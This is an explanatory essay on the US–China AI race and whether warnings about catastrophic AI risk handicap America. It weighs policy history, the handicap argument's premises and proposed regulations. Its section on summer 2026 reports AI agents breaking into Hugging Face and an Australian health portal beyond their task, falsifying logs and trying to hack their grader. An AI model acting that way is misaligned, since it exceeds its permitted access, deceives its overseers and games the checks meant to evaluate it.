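# Does Acknowledging the Risk of AI Catastrophe Handicap the United States Against China?

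## The US–China AI competition and the risk of losing control

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. People in Washington usually call this relationship a race. Scientists and company heads have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, in particular by escaping human control. Many American officials and investors argue that these warnings slow American companies and so help China, while their opponents hold that a country can take the danger seriously and still compete. The disagreement sharpened in the second half of 2026, after AI systems built by an American company attacked computers without being asked to.

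### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write an essay, correct a computer program or summarise a contract. Companies increasingly run such models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps, without a person approving each step. The best-known American builders are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea, the heads of these Chinese companies have said they want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

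The pace of AI development depends in large part on compute, the computing power supplied by advanced chips in data centres. To train a model, developers run vast quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. With more compute, they can train a larger model, run more experiments and serve more users. The prevailing view in Silicon Valley is that adding compute to today's language models will lead to AGI, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Chinese developers have much less to spend. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

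Compute is also the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Ideas and code cross borders quickly, but advanced chips come from a handful of firms, above all the American designer Nvidia, and Washington uses export controls to decide which chips China may buy. In November 2026 the limit was Nvidia's second-tier H200, which Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had just moved to restrict one way around the limit, renting computing power in data centres outside China.

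### What losing control means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers can no longer reliably correct or stop them. It could happen because developers do not write a frontier model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by rewarding the outputs they want, and it may learn something slightly different, such as how to get a high score from the grader without doing the task. Researchers call the effort to make what a model learns match what its developers intend alignment. A mismatch is a nuisance in a weak model, but if the model can plan and break into other computers, its developers could be unable to correct it.

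In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control separately from the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism and from serious economic disruption. In misuse, a person wants the harm and the model follows that person's instructions, so a criminal who has a model write malicious software has not lost control of it. Job loss requires no malice and can result from systems that work exactly as their makers hoped.

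Misuse and loss of control also call for different remedies. A developer can limit misuse by screening customers and blocking dangerous requests, but these measures do little about a model that causes harm unprompted. For loss of control, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A government competing with a rival may accept a dangerous tool as long as its own side holds it, but that reasoning fails for a system that nobody controls.

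### The incidents of summer 2026

Until recently, the case for worrying about loss of control rested largely on theory and laboratory demonstrations. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world and developers would have had little to study during a pause.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, drawing on Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Amodei adds that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that they tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government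 portal for health data. Amodei also describes similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic during cybersecurity evaluations.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same faults and greater skill could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a competing laboratory, and it assumes that capabilities keep climbing while alignment stays roughly where it was. Whether or not the forecast is right, hundreds of agents did act against their developers' intentions in July and covered their tracks. This was a partial loss of control by the definition above, since nothing indicates that the agents became impossible to stop.

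### How competition with China became the frame

By the time of these incidents, Washington had been discussing AI as a contest with China for nine years. *Transformer* dates the fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, the *New Yorker* later reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate over Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold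 increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration acted on much of this in October 2022, when it imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, which gave new force to existing ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whichever country had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all of that was true, slowing China down mattered more than almost anything else.

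At this stage, the people who feared an AI catastrophe were often the same people who feared China. Jason Matheny, an official whom reporters have linked to the chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk, funded two of the research centres that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a group of allied countries to build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to the chips. The idea that the two concerns naturally conflict is therefore fairly recent, at least in Washington.

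The split became clear in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The next day, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of the inauguration, and the model persuaded many Americans that the race was close. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies with no guarantee that China would do the same.

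That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan set out to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the construction of data centres and discourage state laws on AI. But the goal had changed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress towards victory, though Biden's officials would have considered it a setback.

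*Transformer* argues more broadly that the technology industry promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it served the industry's interests. The article documents those interests well, showing that companies cited China when they asked for public contracts, lighter regulation and looser copyright rules. The companies could still be right, and the better evidence against the idea of a race concerns China itself. Beijing's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool compute for building it. However, the State Council's own goal for 2030 and the stated ambitions of China's laboratories are evidence for a race. The article also discloses that the publication's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives *Transformer* its own tie to one side of the older debate.

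The framing also had effects in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Autumn 2026 and the US–China channel

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, which he calls pacing and distinguishes from a halt. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. In November he proposed legislation to slow that rate, but still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Altman publicly called for more caution on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma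 çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Even Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, had changed his emphasis. In an essay of 22 November, which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* summarises, he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

Trump was unwilling to slow AI development. He opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which his administration had renamed "super intelligence", or SI. He called it "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

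His officials were meanwhile talking to Beijing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. The next day, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts side by side. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". The word "next" in both texts fits Roytburg's account better than reports that called the November talks the first.

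Loss of control was on the agenda for the US–China AI dialogue from the start. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Earlier in the year, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

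Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, much as happened in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The first step has some support in China. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute there, rejected the American calls to slow down but suggested mandatory incident reporting modelled on civil aviation, DonanımHaber reported.

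Progress since September has been mostly verbal. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 16 November, Washington issued its new rules on rented computing power, and Beijing objected.

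Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to a Chinese state media account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent afterwards described a narrower agreement that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement.

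On 20 November Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China lead. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due by November or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

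## The argument and its premises

The handicap argument is the claim that acknowledging catastrophic AI risk puts the United States at a disadvantage against China. Acknowledgment means a public statement, by a government or a laboratory, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Such a statement restricts nothing by itself. Restraint means any act that limits AI development or release, from mandatory testing to a complete halt. Proponents often treat the two as the same, although most of what they say is about restraint.

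### What proponents have said

Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has made the case most often. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who warn that AI may cause a catastrophe, and the "complex" is Sacks's term for a network of groups that a few wealthy donors fund. He pointed to surveys in which Chinese respondents were far more hopeful about AI than Americans, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

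At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks linked this mood to legislation. He feared a "fit of pessimism" and called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury", as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. He worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws.

On 8 June, Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was objecting to "an FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. In July, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American ones, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a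 push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, in a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes.

In September leading US politicians took up the theme. On 8 September Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him putting it more bluntly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

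Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and Trump responded the next day. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who "shouldn't be bringing it up", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

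House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on the same day that "China will overlap us", apparently meaning overtake, if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

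The reasoning is older than the present dispute. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month freeze on AI research, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). It argued that advocates of a "unilateral halt" had not considered how a halt might "erode our existing advantages", and cited the Soviet Union, which had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead. This objection concerns a halt by one country alone. In September 2026, Hal Brands argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that the United States can do both if Washington gets serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

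Johnson and Bessent oppose a pause, but in these remarks neither objects to people saying that AI is dangerous. Only Sacks, who talks of pessimism and propaganda, and Trump, who complains about people "bringing it up", criticize the warnings themselves.

### The five premises

The argument that warning of AI catastrophe handicaps the United States relies on claims that its proponents rarely state separately. Here, "the lead" means the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

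1. Acknowledgment leads to restraint.
2. Restraint slows American laboratories by an amount that matters beside the lead.
3. China does not slow equally, so it gains.
4. Separately, Beijing reads acknowledgment as weakness and exploits it.
5. A Chinese lead is worse than the accident risk that restraint would remove.

The claim that acknowledging the risk leads to restraint is about American politics. In Sacks's version, donors pay for warnings, the warnings make the public fearful, and that fear leads to state laws and approval rules. The sequence can stop at any step, for instance if voters worry about AI but Congress passes nothing.

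The effect of restraint on the American lead depends on how much it also slows China. Suppose that the lead is *L* months, that restraint delays American laboratories by *d* months, and that this delays Chinese laboratories by *c* months because they have fewer American advances to copy. The new lead is *L* − *d* + *c*. Take Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the lead and an invented American delay of three months. If China is not delayed, the lead falls to between three and six months. If China is delayed by two months, the lead falls to between five and eight. China would take the lead only if the net delay, *d* − *c*, exceeded *L*. The argument does not require this, since a shorter lead is already a loss. But if a warning has only a one-in-three chance of causing the restraint, the expected reduction in the lead is a third as large.

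Sacks and Bessent speak as if *c* were zero. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this a "common intuition" and disputes it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a commentator's newsletter of August 2026, supports the intuition by arguing that pacing would be "unilateral technological disarmament" because doomerism has not spread in China as it has in America. The newsletter also argues that a treaty is unlikely to help, because inspectors could not check what Chinese laboratories were doing. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* is similarly skeptical of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that four more countries have acquired the bomb since it took effect.

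People who warn about AI accept part of this argument. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, but conceded in June 2026 that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Philstar, 2026).

None of the politicians quoted above says outright that Beijing reads acknowledgment as weakness. Dossier's account of the Paris climate agreement comes closest, with Washington promising deep, immediate emissions cuts while Beijing gained fifteen years. There is some sign of this view in China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that fast Chinese progress had "made US companies nervous" and prompted their calls to slow down (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). But Ma also predicted that no American company would actually slow down.

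Proponents mostly defend the claim that a Chinese lead is worse than the accident risk by describing how bad losing would be. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation that Transformer quotes. In June, Bessent also called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

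These statements cover only half of a comparison, leaving out how bad an accident would be and how much less likely restraint would make it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth does make the comparison, though only for military AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which reports his and Vance's remarks, disagrees with both.

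### Which conclusions need which premises

"Acknowledgment handicaps America" can mean several things, and they do not stand or fall together.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgment costs the United States part of its lead | Warnings lead to restraint (1), restraint costs months that matter (2), and China does not slow equally (3) |
| Acknowledgment weakens Washington in its dealings with Beijing | Beijing reads it as weakness and exploits it (4) |
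| The United States should not restrain its laboratories | Restraint costs months (2), China does not slow equally (3), and a Chinese lead is worse than the risk removed (5) |
| Officials and laboratories should stop warning | Either 1, 2, 3 and 5 together, or 4 along with a judgement that warnings do more harm than good |

The conclusion about Washington's dealings with Beijing could be true even if warnings never delayed an American laboratory. If Congress passed no law and every company worked at full speed, Chinese negotiators could still decide that the Americans were frightened and ask for access to better chips in exchange for talking about safety. The harm would then come from what Beijing believed about American resolve, and figures showing that American laboratories were moving fast would not remove it.

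The case against restraint does not depend on what anyone says about catastrophe. A company that holds a model back because it fears a lawsuit loses as many months as it would if it feared extinction. Evidence that restraint causes serious delays is therefore weak evidence against warnings, unless the warnings cause the restraint.

### A warning's truth and its effects

Proponents often add a separate argument that there is no serious danger to warn about. In a telephone call broadcast at a conference on 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks told Fox in June that AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it". In the same interview, he also said that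 Anthropic's Mythos model was at the level of a cyber weapon and that he was open to evidence.

If the danger is imaginary, the United States has no reason to restrain its laboratories, with or without China, so the premises about the lead are unnecessary. The handicap argument is worth examining because it might hold even if the danger is real.

Whether a warning is true and what effects it has are separate questions. A finance minister who announces that a bank is short of cash may be right and may still start a run on it. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the US government banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban's commercial effect on Anthropic's position against its Chinese competitors was the same whether or not that fear was justified.

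A person can consistently accept the danger and reject the remedy. *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that AI "carries immense risks" and that the safety movement has "identified important problems", but it still opposes a pause. Conversely, someone could think the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated but welcome its effects, if it led companies to secure their systems against ordinary thieves.

### Regulatory capture and other interests

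Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. In this dispute it means, more narrowly, that established companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow and newer rivals cannot. Sacks made the charge against Amodei as soon as the call for pacing appeared. On 13 September he told laboratories that found their own models frightening to go ahead and slow down, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also wrote that their motives were not "purely altruistic", since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Bessent repeated the charge to a House committee on 15 September, saying that capture by the large laboratories "will stop innovation" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

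The charge is plausible for some rules, because a company with a large safety staff can pass an independent test more cheaply than a start-up can. But Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block frontier models that fail such tests, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, and few start-ups can afford to build a frontier model. The charge is stronger against rules that would also cover small developers and the open models that Bessent wants to encourage.

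It also fits badly with the same camp's other claims. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A set of rules cannot both entrench the large laboratories and bankrupt them. And Sacks's point about liability assumes that the models could do serious damage, since a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over harm its models cannot cause.

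Proof that Anthropic wanted rules purely to hurt its competitors would not affect the handicap argument, because it would not show whether those rules would slow American AI or whether the danger is real. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, a movement that provides much of the money for AI safety, made this point about donors. He told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

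Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work Sacks cited, traces more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors, of which Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. The foundation replied that it funds nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of separate groups, from university laboratories to blogs, and their similar language does not show that anyone coordinates them.

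The interests against a slowdown are larger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Sacks has a venture capital firm.

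Politicians had their own reasons, with midterm elections less than two months away. Trump had tied himself to data centres that many towns were trying to block, and Bloomberg judged that Bessent's remarks of 8 September were aimed at people who objected to data centres near their homes. Warning about AI carried little political risk for a candidate on the other side. About eight in ten Americans share the concerns about its security threats, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

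### The argument at its strongest

Someone making the argument fairly would concede that the danger may be real, say nothing about motives, and leave room for safety measures. Sacks wrote in July that America could win "while addressing risks in a targeted way". Johnson said on 15 September that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers. In June, Trump signed an order that lets companies volunteer their models for government review. But these men object to an approval gate, a rule that bars a company from releasing a model until an agency consents.

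There are good reasons to single out gates. A gate delays every model that has to pass through it, including the safe ones, whereas a measure aimed at hacking tools, for example, affects only the dangerous function. A gate is also hard to remove, which helps explain why Sacks and Johnson can tell laboratories to slow down if they wish and still treat every month of delay as important. A company that slows by choice can speed up again when a Chinese rival comes close, which it cannot do while waiting for an agency.

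Most importantly, an American gate on model releases applies only to Americans. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, American regulators have no direct control over the release. Restraint at home would then remove only part of the danger. A person could think the risk of catastrophe is grave and still judge that the United States would give up months of its lead for very little safety.

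In this version of the argument, acknowledging the risk matters because of the kind of law it encourages. Legislators can write a narrow rule against a specific danger, such as help with building a biological weapon. But if laboratory heads tell them that AI might escape all human control, legislators have nothing specific to prohibit, and the obvious response is to create a general power to stop releases.

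Two difficulties remain. First, if Chinese laboratories are close behind because they copy American models, a gate that holds those models back may also slow the Chinese, the possibility represented by *c* in the arithmetic above. Second, targeted measures suit misuse better than loss of control, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked the agents to carry out.

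## Does warning of catastrophe lead to restraint?

The handicap argument starts from the premise that warnings of catastrophe lead to restraint. The word "regulation" hides how much restraint is at stake, because people use it both for a duty to publish test results and for a ban on building new models. A government or company that takes the danger seriously can go up five steps:

1. say that the risk exists;
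2. measure it, by testing models, reporting incidents or admitting outside evaluators;
3. attach conditions to release, so that a model that fails a test stays off the market;
4. limit the pace of development, for example with a compulsory wait between one generation of models and the next;
5. stop development, for a time or for good.

Acknowledging that the risk exists restricts nothing. Measuring it becomes a restraint when the law requires it, though a developer that reports its test results can still release the model on schedule. The approval gates that Sacks and Johnson oppose begin when governments set conditions on release. If warnings work as Sacks describes, governments that acknowledge the risk should tend to set at least some conditions of this kind.

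### Acknowledgments that slowed little or nothing

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory. The signatories made no commitments, and the three executives' companies kept building larger models. Anthropic released Claude 2 six weeks later, and Google released Gemini in December. An open letter in March 2023 had asked laboratories to spend six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no leading laboratory complied.

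Governments also acknowledged the risk in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. They conceded that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test frontier models, with voluntary cooperation from developers. Because China signed the same declaration, it is hard to see how this acknowledgment could have put only the United States at a disadvantage.

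In a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement concerned one military use of AI and had no bearing on how fast anyone trained a model. The two leaders did not say that the technology itself might escape control.

Trump conceded even less in his executive order of 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing America's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions nothing closer to catastrophe than "new cyber and national security considerations". Under the order, officials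 will develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and developers may give the government early access to their strongest models. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

Even so, the order nearly failed. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR describes the June order as a scaled-back version, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. If Sacks's concerns did prompt the rejection, one well-placed opponent was able to delay a measure that imposed no obligations.

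The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, commits the companies to more. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee all of it. They also promised to watch for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to keep their models from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining unintended access. That last promise is in substance about loss of control, but the quoted passages mention "a safe future for everyone" without describing what might prevent one.

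The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. For now, they have agreed to measure the risk, but no one can penalise a company that stops measuring it.

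### Where warnings led further

The strongest evidence for Sacks's sequence comes from the Biden years. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Biden signed an order on AI safety. It called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems and required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. By July 2024 the administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies and then Apple, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

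This compulsory measurement was a mild form of restraint, but new models did not need approval. For frontier models, the Biden order that Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies imposed a duty to report. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct following Trump's revocation.

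California went through a similar sequence. SB 1047, the bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state but does not require permission to release a model.

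California's SB 53 explicitly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include a model evading its developer's control. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. In California, warnings clearly led to a law, but one without the condition on release that had been proposed earlier.

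Amodei now wants Congress to go further. In June, Anthropic proposed compulsory tests for AI models and a power to block those that fail. The rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 operations of computation to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. In his outline of 30 November, Amodei added limits on the pace of development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

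Another rule would let the government block a model's training or release when its abilities pass a set limit and its safeguards have not kept up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Federal law would set a minimum, states could be stricter, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued for harm. Opponents of regulation say warnings will produce this kind of general power.

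Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

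Congress has passed neither proposal. Amodei's proposal met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*), but Trump can veto what they pass.

Some people who share Amodei's fears doubt his rules would restrain much. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing in Amodei's outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argued that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could carry on as before with official approval.

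Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for caution about how warnings turn into law. In October it circulated a confidential draft bill that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of catastrophe has the same numbers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported.

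The best version of the handicap argument is that talk of catastrophe pushes legislators towards broad powers because it gives them nothing specific to prohibit. Anthropic's draft instead used catastrophe to limit the government's powers, allowing it to act only on dangers that reached that threshold. Legislators can write a law about catastrophe that grants either broad or narrow powers.

### Warnings or incidents

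By late 2026 it had become hard to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of actual events, though the order in which they occurred helps somewhat.

| Measure | Furthest step | Outcome | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Measuring, compulsory | Revoked in January 2025 | The open letter and the extinction statement |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Conditions on release | Vetoed | Warnings, without a major incident |
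| SB 53, 2025 | Measuring, compulsory | In force | Warnings, without a major incident |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Measuring, voluntary | In force | Anthropic's Mythos model |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Measuring, voluntary | Signed, not enforceable | The attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for pacing |
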